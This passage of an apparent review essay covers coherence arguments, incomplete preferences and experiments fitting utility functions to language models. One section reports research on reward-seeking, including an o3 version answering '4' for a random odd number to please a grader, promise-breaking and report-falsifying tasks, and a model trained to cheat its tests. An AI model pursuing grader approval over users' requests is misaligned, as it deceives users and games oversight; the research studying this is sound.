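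An agent that plans ahead can follow this rule without ever choosing something it likes less. Suppose it has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires Z. This goes against the agent's preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then Z is also worse than X, so the agent gave up X for a choice between two worse options. An agent that saw this coming would have kept X. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can reason backward from later choices to earlier ones.

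Some philosophers had already defended incomplete preferences outside the debate about AI. Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) argues that rationality doesn't require completeness. Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* starts from a choice between a scuba diving holiday and a safari, and concludes that someone who can't compare them can still choose rationally over time. Bales was less sure that these arguments carry over to predictions about AI, and suspected that the money pump for completeness succeeds there.

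### Do other theorems fill the gap?

Some readers objected that Thornley had defined coherence theorems too narrowly. Yudkowsky uses the term for any result showing that an agent must be consistent in some way to avoid a corresponding kind of self-defeating behavior. One commenter proved such a theorem, showing that an agent with a fixed price for every swap cannot have certain circular preferences if no series of trades can drain its money. The objection is correct about how people use the term. But the argument about AI needs the conclusion that agents maximize expected utility, and the commenter agreed that no theorem derives this from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone.

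Wald's complete class theorem comes closest. It is about choices whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. Suppose an agent has these options:

| | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Option 3 | 4 | 4 |

Tossing a fair coin between options 1 and 2 gives an expected utility of 5 whatever the weather, so it dominates option 3. Option 3 is also not the best choice at any probability of rain, because option 1 or option 2 always has an expected utility of at least 5. If option 3 gave a utility of 6 in both cases, nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for anyone who thought the chance of rain was between 40% and 60%. Roughly stated, the theorem is that a way of choosing is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities.

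This connects avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing expected utility without assuming that the agent has probabilities, but it does assume that the agent has utilities. If the agent can't rank the album against the egg, we have no numbers to put in the table.

One commenter gave a separate argument for completeness. If an agent has no preference between two things, it has no reason to object when a trader swaps them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump. This doesn't work on an agent that follows Thornley's rule, because it will refuse the swap that would leave it worse off. The commenter also compared such agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing, and asked for an example of a powerful agent that escapes the theorem. The comparison doesn't fit the agent with the egg, which does want the dollar. But the request for an example is reasonable, because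 a proof that such agents are possible doesn't show that capable AI systems will be like them.

Another reader thought the whole dispute missed the point, because the theorems are only moderate evidence and the main reason to use expected utility is that so much successful work on learning, control and games is built on it. That success is a good reason to use expected utility to model systems that pursue goals, but a weaker reason to expect every capable system to fit the model.

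### Pizza by contract

An agent can avoid being pumped and still pass up free gains. Suppose the agent with the egg trades only when it prefers what it is offered. Nobody can take its dollar through a series of trades. But if it starts with only the egg, and could trade the egg for the album and then the album for the egg and a dollar, it will refuse the first trade and miss the dollar. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* is partly about whether this matters. One speaker argues that competition gives systems a strong reason not to let others drain their resources, but no similarly strong reason to take every free gain. The other expects very capable AI systems to do both.

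John Wentworth, a researcher who had earlier defended incomplete preferences, came to think that missed gains matter. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that trades only when all its members agree. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a trade. Three of the toppings have these utilities:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
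|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract under which John and David each give up their veto with some probability, chosen so that anchovy is the final pizza exactly as often as before.

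Suppose without the contract David and John would end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. The contract might change these odds to 20%, 30% and 50%. David's expected utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 2.1 to 2.2. Once a random draw has settled which vetoes remain, the committee may have a complete ranking. If it doesn't, another contract is possible, so Wentworth and Lorell expect incomplete preferences to disappear over time.

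Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument and point out some weaknesses. For example, it assumes that John and David expect the same offers, and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Readers added that contracts can be expensive and that bargaining can fail when people have private information.

Thornley replied that the missed gains come from the vetoes, not from the incomplete preferences. An agent that plans ahead can compare whole sequences of trades and reject any sequence worse than another it could follow. If it knows somebody will offer pepperoni for anchovy, it will accept the anchovy. An agent that doesn't look ahead will miss the pepperoni, but it won't notice, so it has no reason to change itself.

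A designer or a training algorithm might detect what the agent misses. Wentworth and Lorell mention this possibility, and it is the strongest part of their case, because a training algorithm can reward the results of a whole series of choices even if the network considers them one at a time. But completing the agent's preferences doesn't always help. Suppose a short-sighted agent has no preference between A and B and must choose one. Half the time, taking B would lead to an offer of something better than A, and the other half, taking A would lead to an offer of something better than B. The agent makes the wrong choice half the time whether it always takes A, always takes B or tosses a coin. Training would push it toward a preference only if one kind of offer were more common than the other.

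Wentworth's other objection was that even agents that plan ahead don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley replies that the agent can treat the unknown offers as part of a lottery. If there is an even chance that someone will later offer pepperoni for anchovy, and the agent would accept, then taking the anchovy now is a lottery with equal chances of anchovy and pepperoni. The agent can compare this lottery with keeping the mushroom, and if it has no preference between them, neither choice is a mistake.

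*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proves general results of this kind. Petersen's agent considers all its possible plans and rejects any that are worse than another available plan. It chooses freely among the rest, and later avoids anything worse than what it could have had. Such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, and never has to choose against its preferences. The objection that incomplete preferences must lead to dominated strategies therefore fails for agents that plan ahead with a good model of the choices they will face. The objection is stronger against agents without such a model, and Thornley has reported being less confident than before that advanced AI would know its future trades in advance.

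### Acting as if the preferences were complete

Thornley's rule also changes the agent's later choices. After the agent has turned down the egg with the dollar, it will refuse the egg alone and keep the album, like an agent that prefers the album to the egg. After enough choices like this, it might act as if it had a complete ranking of everything. This would matter because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist shutdown.

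Petersen answered that choosing an option is different from preferring it. Once a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Wentworth objected that for purposes such as shutdown, the system's behavior after it has settled on a plan is what matters, and that from then on it acts as though its preferences were complete.

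Petersen also proves a limit on this effect when the agent meets options it hadn't foreseen. Suppose each option combines some amount of cash with either an egg or an album, and no amount on offer settles the choice between an egg and an album. However many choices the agent has made, it can still choose freely between the best egg option and the best album option. The proof assumes that options fall neatly into groups like these.

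Wentworth is right about a single run of the agent. Once the run is under way, an observer can find a utility function that fits everything the agent does. But that function may not fit the next run. One copy of the agent may choose the album over the egg plus the dollar, while another chooses the egg alone over the album. No single utility function fits both choices, so we could not have used one to predict both.

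These two copies also show that the rule's reliance on memory is a weakness. Neither copy has taken anything worse than an option it turned down itself. But if the same trader dealt with both, the first copy would have given the trader an egg and a dollar for an album, and the second would have given an album for an egg. The trader would be a dollar richer, and the copies together would have the same egg and album as before but no dollar. To prevent this, they would need a shared record of what each has turned down, or a shared ranking of eggs and albums.

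## 2018 to 2026: what an expected-utility description rules out, and whether training pushes toward it

No single utility function fits both copies of Thornley's agent if the outcomes are eggs, albums and dollars. But suppose each copy chose by tossing a coin. The first got heads and took the album over the egg plus the dollar, and the second got tails and took the egg alone over the album. If we count the result of the toss as part of the outcome, one utility function fits both copies. It assigns 1 to "album after heads" and "egg after tails", and 0 to everything else.

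In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a similar trick works for any agent whatever. Let a history be the complete record of what an agent observes and does, and let its policy be the rule that fixes its action at each point in a history. For any policy, we can define

u(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one the policy would choose, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets a utility of 1 for certain, and no option has an expected utility above 1. So every policy maximizes expected utility for some utility function.

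Shah's own version gives one point for each action that matches the policy, and a reader who had coauthored a paper with the same construction noticed a gap in it. Suppose a robot twitches until its battery dies after 100 steps. If it stopped for one step to plug itself in, it would lose one point but gain many more by twitching for longer, so the policy of only twitching would not have the highest total. The points have to stop for good once the agent departs from its policy to close this gap. This technicality matters for safety because a robot that tried to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to secure its supply of electricity, while a robot whose motors follow a random number generator would not.

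The random robot fits the construction if its history includes the generator's numbers. Its policy might be to move left on even numbers and right on odd ones, in which case u is 1 for the histories in which it always does so. A robot that always takes whichever option has the label "A" also fits. Neither has a goal in any ordinary sense, so Shah argued that we can't infer from an AI's coherence alone that it has goals. Omohundro's forecast doesn't show that a coherent AI has goals either, because it starts from a system that already has them and derives the utility function from them.

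Shah also questioned the common worry that even a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. If we mistakenly assign 1 instead of 0 to a history in which Shah stubs a toe, the function is slightly wrong, but the worst result is a stubbed toe. The worry makes sense for functions that are wrong about something general, such as what makes a person's life go well, but the axioms don't require an AI's utility function to be of that kind.

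### Which differences count

The fruit trader who pays a penny per swap and ends up with the same apple and 97 cents of its dollar was supposed to be a clear violation. Whether it is one depends on what we count as an outcome:

| What counts as an outcome | Further assumption | Does a utility function fit the three trades? |
|---|---|---|
| The fruit | None | No |
| The fruit and the money | None | Yes, if an apple with 97 cents is better than an apple with a dollar |
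| The fruit and the money | More money is always better | No |
| The whole history | None | Yes |

In the last row, the trader wanted to go around the circle and paid three cents to do it. People also pay for round trips. An AI Impacts essay replying to Shah gives the example of an airline that boasts of pumping a customer for money by selling them a flight to Paris and another one home. The customer has nothing to worry about, because they wanted to visit Paris and then come home.

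If outcomes are whole histories, expected-utility theory no longer constrains an agent's behavior. The axioms only rule out conflicts between choices, and choices can conflict only if they involve the same outcomes. An agent never faces the same history twice, because its second choice always has the first one in its past. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still restricts the agent's preferences between lotteries over complete histories, but nobody can offer an agent such lotteries. Bales's point that coherence tells us little unless we know something about the utility function follows from this.

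A much smaller change in the outcomes is enough to make the usual Allais answers consistent with expected utility. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.2, but winning nothing after turning down a certain million has a utility of −2. In the first choice, the gamble is then worth 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.99, so the certain million is better. In the second choice, the gamble for $5 million is worth 0.12 and the alternative 0.11. This description is reasonable, because many people would bitterly regret losing a certain million. But if we allow every such distinction, nobody can violate independence.

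One of Shah's critics objected that in practice we usually know which outcomes to use. Even a bacterium has limited energy. If we count only the energy it spends and the food it finds, expected utility theory predicts that it won't swim back and forth between the same two spots for nothing. That prediction could be false, so it has content. Shah agreed, and said the target was only the abstract argument, which assumes only that a system is intelligent or coherent.

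For economists, too, an expected-utility description rules out some behavior because they decide before looking at the data that the outcomes are goods or sums of money, and that more is better. Nobody has made that decision in advance for a trained network. Suppose a language model always picks the first of two options. If the outcomes are just the options themselves, its choices contradict each other when we swap the order, but if an outcome also includes the option's position, its choices are consistent.

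Defining utility over only the final state of the world doesn't solve the problem, because it ignores how that state came about. Two histories may end with the same working program, but in one the programmer broke a promise to get there. Many people care about that difference, and designers may want an AI system to act on it. For example, a trading system could copy a profit-maximizing trader whenever the trade is legal and otherwise do nothing. It would maximize a utility function over actions as well as results, and it might make nearly as much money as the trader. The useful descriptions include more than the final state and less than the whole history, but the axioms don't determine what to include.

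### Grace on pressure toward coherence

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), written primarily by Katja Grace, accepts Shah's construction but says people draw too much from it. Shah's argument is about what coherence logically rules out. A forecast depends on which behavior coherence makes more or less likely, and coherence can change those probabilities a great deal without reducing any to zero.

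Grace's other objection is that an agent can look coherent from outside without being coherent. Suppose there are two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit and talk. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically, but we expect the second to drive off once its couple settles the argument. Similarly, a creature that twitches on the ground might have preferences that its twitching doesn't serve. If it can notice this and change, it will, even though an observer could have invented a utility function under which every twitch was optimal.

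In a more practical example, a software assistant prefers its user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, but it weighs these differently in different comparisons and ends up giving the gym money for nothing. An observer could say that the assistant likes agreeing to things, but if the inconsistent weights really cause this behavior, the assistant and its makers have a reason to change them. Grace points out that if you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have done better together.

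This reply replaces the as-if reading with the mechanism reading. It works only for systems that contain something like preferences, and AI Impacts says that other systems may face no pressure to become coherent. Even a system with preferences has to be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make fixing it worthwhile, and be able to change its own preferences. It also has to respond to the loss by wanting to become coherent. It might instead conclude that losing money is good, since it approved of every trade that led to the loss, as in the second row of the fruit table.

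Grace also guesses at where reform would lead. Someone who is vague about whether a red ball is worth 10 or 15 blue ones will probably settle on about 12, and is very unlikely to develop a taste for one particular sequence of red and blue. Inconsistency also wastes effort, as when a company cycles through three chief executives with different plans, so an agent that becomes more coherent will usually pursue roughly its old aims more forcefully. These guesses are plausible, and they explain why we shouldn't expect to meet many agents like Shah's twitching robot. They also give us a reason to look at an agent's initial aims, since reform would mostly preserve them.

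It is unclear how strong the pressure is. Grace notes that people have stayed inconsistent about the Allais choices through a very long history, and according to the AI Impacts page, the pressure may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed AI systems anyway, but he bases this on facts about what people want to build and how they build it, and says no coherence theorem supports it.

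### Grading later outcomes

In a later comment on Shah's post, Yudkowsky said that the post misses how the argument works in practice. He argued that almost any reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will give a low grade to a strategy that runs in circles. Evolution does much the same to animals, which is why most of them behave in daily life as if they had ranked their desires. An agent could in principle prefer going around the circle, but that doesn't make training likely to produce one.

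A grader that scores final results gives Yudkowsky's argument its content, because it fixes a set of outcomes and ranks them. The ranking can't be circular, since scores are numbers. If the fruit trader's reward is the money it has left, it loses three cents of reward each time it trades in a circle, whatever preferences we attribute to it. The grader is therefore a good answer to the question of who chooses the outcomes for a network.

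Another commenter in the thread answered that the argument now has two parts. The first is that later outcomes are what matter to the agent, and the second is a claim about what a very capable agent of that kind would do. Coherence arguments support only the second. The commenter accepted that training could make the first true, especially training on tasks whose results a program can check, such as math and coding problems, which AI companies already use heavily. But that is a prediction about what developers will do and what networks will learn from it, so it needs separate evidence.

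The commenter illustrated the gap with a class of teenagers playing a stock market game. None of them wants to finish with a lot of play money, and all of them want the share prices to show funny numbers like 69 and 666. Nobody will take the enormous, obvious chances of riskless profit that result. Another reader replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who trade consistently. That is true if someone in the game is trying to make money and if players who lose money also lose their influence on prices. For a network in training, the equivalent condition is that the inconsistency reduces reward often enough for the training algorithm to respond.

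A simple calculation shows how much this condition matters. Suppose that 20% of a network's attempts at a task go in circles, and that each round of training changes the share of every kind of attempt in proportion to its average reward. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also make high-scoring behavior more common. If going in circles always lowers the reward by 3%, its share falls to about 1.2% after 100 rounds. If it lowers the reward by 3% in only one task out of 100, its share is still 19.5% after 100 rounds and 15.6% after 1,000. If the swaps don't lower the reward at all, the share stays at 20%.

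So training of this kind should remove inconsistencies that come up often and lower the score substantially, and leave many others in place. Bales reached a similar conclusion about competition between companies, but here we can say more about where the inconsistencies will remain. They will be in choices that the training tasks rarely contain and in choices between outcomes that the grader scores equally. If developers grade each step an agent takes as well as the final result, the agent may also learn preferences about its own actions.

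### Measuring what a network is after

Researchers can test whether training supplies the missing premise. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) began their tests of successive versions of o3 with trivial choices of programming style, such as whether to write a repeated operation in Python as a for-loop or as a more compact list comprehension. They trained one copy on made-up documents in which graders reward comprehensions and users want for-loops, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. The "grader gap" is how often the first copy writes comprehensions minus how often the second does.

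The training documents for both copies described both styles, which helps to rule out simpler explanations. If the documents had said only that graders like comprehensions, the model might have used more of them just because the documents mentioned them, or because it inferred that users like them too. The experimenters put the claims in training documents because a model may treat a claim about graders in its instructions as a test. In one case, a late version of o3 did act on such a claim. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4.

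Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favor of the grader tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small and changed much less. This makes it unlikely that later versions were just more obedient to whatever they had read. The figures reported earlier for the promise-breaking task give a gap of 16 percentage points for the early version and 78 for the late one. A similar pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

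To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained separate copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy favored the party it had learned to please. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the same model to cheat on its tests, and its gap was 86 points, up from 33 before that training. The gap changed far less in a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5.

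These results are evidence for one way of defining the outcomes, whereas Shah's construction would have allowed any. Suppose one copy of the model writes comprehensions and the other writes for-loops. If the outcomes are styles of code, the two copies have opposite preferences. If the outcomes are the grader's approval and disapproval, the copies have the same preferences and differ only in their beliefs. Only the second description predicts what the model will do when its beliefs change.

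They also had some evidence of a stable aim, though that aim does not explain all the results. Højmark and colleagues report in their paper on the same experiments that both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break far fewer promises, probably because both drew attention to honesty. The documents thus changed more than the model's beliefs about its grader. A model that pleases graders as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, would also look the same in these tests, but could behave very differently once graders had no power over it.

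The effect may not be general either. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. A single small replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

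None of these experiments tests the axioms. Each copy of the model reads that the grader rewards one thing and not the other, and never that the grader has, say, a 30% chance of rewarding it. Expected utility and prospect theory both give a certain outcome a weight of 1 and an impossible outcome a weight of 0, so a model that pursued reward while greatly overweighting small chances of it, as people do with lottery tickets, could have produced exactly the same gaps. The tests also compare two options at a time, so they can't reveal preferences that go in a circle.

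### Traits that spread

The rule in the calculation about circles is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes from one generation to the next. The change in the average level of a trait has two parts:

change in average = Cov(trait, relative success) + change in transmission

The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second part covers changes between parents and offspring. For a network, the individuals are its outputs, and their success is the reward they earn. If half the outputs have a trait and earn 1.2 times the average reward, while the others earn 0.8 times, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1. The share with the trait then rises from 50% to 60%.

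*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested this on a language model learning to solve math problems. The traits were patterns of activity at one stage of the network's calculation, and training could change only the later stages. A given text therefore always produced the same pattern, so a pattern's average could change only if the model wrote different texts. The direction in which a pattern moved matched its correlation with reward at the start of training. The patterns leveled off while the model was still getting better at math, so the initial correlation doesn't determine how far a trait will move.

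*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a formal framework for measuring such pressures and verifies it on different models and training setups. These measurements could help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that paper's toy model, the diversity needed for reward-seeking to take over roughly follows a power law in how common reward-seeking is at the start, so each tenfold drop in that starting level multiplies the required diversity by about the same factor.

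If the hypothesis is right, varied training should tend to produce networks that pursue one kind of outcome across many situations. Yudkowsky's argument depends partly on this, and it would make a utility function over that outcome a much more useful description than one over whole histories. But such a network might still not treat probabilities as the theory requires. Violating independence is a trait whose frequency one could track over a training run. By the same equation, selection would remove it only to the extent that it lowers reward, and math and coding problems rarely involve anything like a choice between a certain million and a gamble that might pay five million.

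## 2023 to 2026: testing language models against the axioms

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Yiting Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT budgets to divide at varying prices, as economists do with people, and used Afriat's index to measure how consistent its choices were. The choices mostly fitted a utility function. But a model could pass such a test by always spending half the money on each of two goods, because that rule maximizes the product of the two quantities at any prices. Later experimenters asked models about many more things.

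### Fitting a utility function to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to a devastating asteroid impact. They showed these in pairs to 23 language models, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". Choosing an outcome did not bring it about, so the answers are stated preferences, unlike the purchases that Samuelson had in mind. An algorithm chose which of the 124,750 possible pairs to ask about, favoring pairs that seemed close in value and outcomes it had rarely used.

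A model may answer the same question differently when asked again, so Mazeika and colleagues repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the outcomes. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, which treats the variation as noise in the utilities. Each time an outcome x comes up, its utility is a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher draw, so

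P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve is below z. If the mean utilities differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1/√1 = 1. Φ(1) is 0.84, so the language model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. With a gap of 2 it should do so 98% of the time, and with no gap half the time.

A program finds the means and variances that best reproduce the answers. Mazeika and colleagues then used these numbers to predict answers to questions the program hadn't used, and the predictions were more accurate for more capable models. They also looked for cycles among three outcomes, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing every answer by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%.

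The fit holds up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven of them, using questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the answers not used for fitting. Small changes of wording don't seem to matter much. GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or put a long software problem before them.

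So a single ranking can predict a model's answers to many questions of the same form, which suggests that the answers aren't haphazard. Mazeika and colleagues call such preferences coherent, by which they mean complete and transitive. Expected utility theory also requires continuity and independence, which concern preferences between lotteries.

### Always answering "A"

Some models choose an option because of where it appears in the prompt. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) offered models pairs of hotel rooms. Llama 3.2 3B always took the first room, Llama 3.3 70B tended to favor the first, and GPT-4o hardly did. The method of Mazeika and colleagues averages over both orders, so a model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time and is recorded as indifferent.

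When the choice was between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. "A" looks like its default answer when neither option is clearly better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's default was "B".

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) provides some support for this reading. Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models a choice between two identical investments with different labels, and scored each model from 0, if it always picked the same label, to 1, if it picked both equally often. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1. A model loses nothing by favoring one label, since it gets the same investment either way.

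However, "A" could also mean that GPT-4o's preferences are incomplete, like those of the person who couldn't rank the Fabergé egg against the wedding album. If GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $4,000, it would not be ranking the car against either sum, although it presumably prefers $4,000 to $3,000. The example doesn't rule this out, because it includes no amounts between $3,000 and $10,000. The Thurstonian model would then hide the incompleteness, because it could give the car a very large variance, making the predicted probability of choosing it close to 50% against both sums. We would see a complete ranking with some noise.

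Forcing a choice can also exaggerate a preference. Mazeika and colleagues used their fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between human lives and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tests how much such results depend on the answer format. A hierarchy of countries appeared when models had to rate pairs of countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but scales with a neutral option gave very different results.

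The hierarchy may still be real, since a model might have a slight preference that it reports only when it must. But an exchange rate can make a slight preference look large. A rate of ten to one means that changing the nationality of one victim affects the answers as much as changing the number of victims from one to ten. The rate could be that high because nationality has a large effect on the answers, or because the number of lives has very little.

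### One ranking or several

The Thurstonian model assumes a single ranking with noise around it. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on five language models. They described violations of seven moral values, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical wellbeing, and asked which of two violations was worse. Each set of choices covered all 21 pairs of values, and six levels of severity, two orders and five models gave 60 sets. The models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output.

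| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | The violation ranked worse gets a probability of at least 50% in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, held firmly | The same, with at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | The probabilities could come from drawing a ranking at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

A chooser can meet the last standard without meeting the first. Suppose a company board picks one of its three directors at random to make each decision, and the directors rank the options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, from best to worst. The board will choose X over Y two-thirds of the time, and will choose Y over Z and Z over X just as often. These probabilities come from a mixture of three rankings, but no single ranking fits them.

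The result of 36 sets out of 60 is far above chance. If coin tosses decided all 21 pairs, only about one set in 416 would fit a ranking. The scoring is also strict, because a set fails if any of its 35 triples forms a circle. If circles occurred independently in 1% of triples, about 30% of sets would fail. The 40% failure rate is therefore closer to the result of Mazeika and colleagues than it looks, although the models and questions were different. The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-5.2, fitted one ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and accounted for six of the eight sets that met the 90% standard.

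The effect of order is more worrying. A model might reasonably rank loyalty differently when the disloyal act is more serious, but there is no good reason for the order to matter. Wasson and colleagues compared 30 pairs of sets that differed only in which violation came first, and the ranking or the circles changed in 26 of them. In one pair, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

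When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, most of this disorder disappeared. Four of the five models now had a single ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for three of the models, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. A made-up example with three violations shows how this can happen:

| | x judged worse than y | y judged worse than z | x judged worse than z |
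|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Each order produces a circle, but the average is a perfect ranking of x, y and z.

Mazeika and colleagues also average over orders, so their method has the same weakness in principle. It probably matters less for their largest models, whose choices rarely depend on the order. Still, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports intransitive patterns even when the prompt and order are fixed, and finds that noise around a single ranking can't account for them. In that study, several rankings predict a model's choices better than one, as they would for the household whose two members take turns shopping.

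### Lotteries

Rankings of sure outcomes can't test the independence axiom, the one people are best known for violating. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added lotteries to their list, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the models' comparisons of it with other items. This utility should equal the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of the lottery's prizes. The average discrepancy was smaller in more capable models, including when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, for example when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

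This is a real test because the two kinds of utility come from different evidence and need not agree. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the gap between two outcomes' utilities is determined by choices between lotteries, while in the Thurstonian model it depends on how reliably the chooser picks one outcome over the other. Someone who always takes $101 over $100 has a large gap between them by Thurstone's method, but may have a tiny one by von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

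But violations can be systematic even when the average discrepancy is small. With the median weights that Tversky and Kahneman measured, a person values a 50% chance of a prize at 0.42 times the value of the prize, while expected utility requires 0.5. These weights violate independence even though the difference is only 0.08.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote a separate test for each of the four axioms and let the models answer "Indifferent". Their examples include:

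| Axiom | Questions | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, in both orders | The same choice both times |
| Transitivity | Three moral choices, compared in pairs | No circle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a chance p of $30 and otherwise $10, with p rising from 0 to 100% | A single switch from one option to the other |
| Independence | $30 or $20; then a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise | The same preference both times |

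Models that reason in writing before they answer passed more often, across several model families. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without this reasoning often fail even basic requirements. Buchanan and Foster seem to contradict this, because eleven of their twelve models satisfied transitivity in at least 95% of the triples scored, even though all twelve had to answer in a single word or letter. Differences between the tests explain part of the gap. A model that answers "A" both before and after the options are swapped fails Tak and colleagues' completeness test, whereas Buchanan and Foster average out such order effects before checking for circular preferences. Buchanan and Foster also asked only about investments with a stated return and risk, which are easier to rank than moral choices.

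The independence test is weaker than it sounds. In both this test and the continuity test, the prompt told the models to maximize their monetary gain, so a model could pass by following instructions. The question in the table is also easy, since $30 is better than $20 and a chance of $30 is better than the same chance of $20. The Allais choices are harder because one option in the first pair is certain, but its counterpart in the second pair is not.

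Tak and colleagues also gave models gambles without telling them what to maximize. When it reasoned first, Qwen3-4B, a small model, took a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected value was higher than the sure amount. It was also offered the same prize for drawing a red ball from either of two urns. One had equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other had unknown proportions. The model strongly favored the known urn. This resembles Ellsberg's result, but it doesn't by itself violate Savage's axioms, because the model might be choosing as if fewer than half the balls in the unknown urn were red. To show a violation, the experimenters would also have to offer a bet on black.

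The twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested were all averse to risk. They describe each investment by its expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, and fit the utility

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where a larger β means more caution. Their estimates of β run from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one investment returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 15%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. With β at 0.003 their utilities are 5.2 and 8.9, and with β at 0.011 they are 3.1 and 0.5. The two models should therefore make opposite choices, and both are consistent with expected utility.

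Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third investment, worse than the other two in both return and risk, changed the odds between those two. GPT-4o scored 0.30 on an index where 1 means no change. That score corresponds to a more than fivefold change in the odds, for instance from 2 to 1 to about 11 to 1. The favorite can stay the same through such a change, so the ranking need not change. But Thurstonian utilities are calculated from these odds, so they are hard to interpret as strengths of preference if an option that nobody should choose can change the odds this much.

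Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if β were 0.0045, and they measured a β of 0.00456 on investments it had not seen in training. So training can make a network's choices closely fit a chosen utility function, at least for one narrow kind of decision. But they wrote that function into the training target, and ordinary training has no such target.

### Asking for prices

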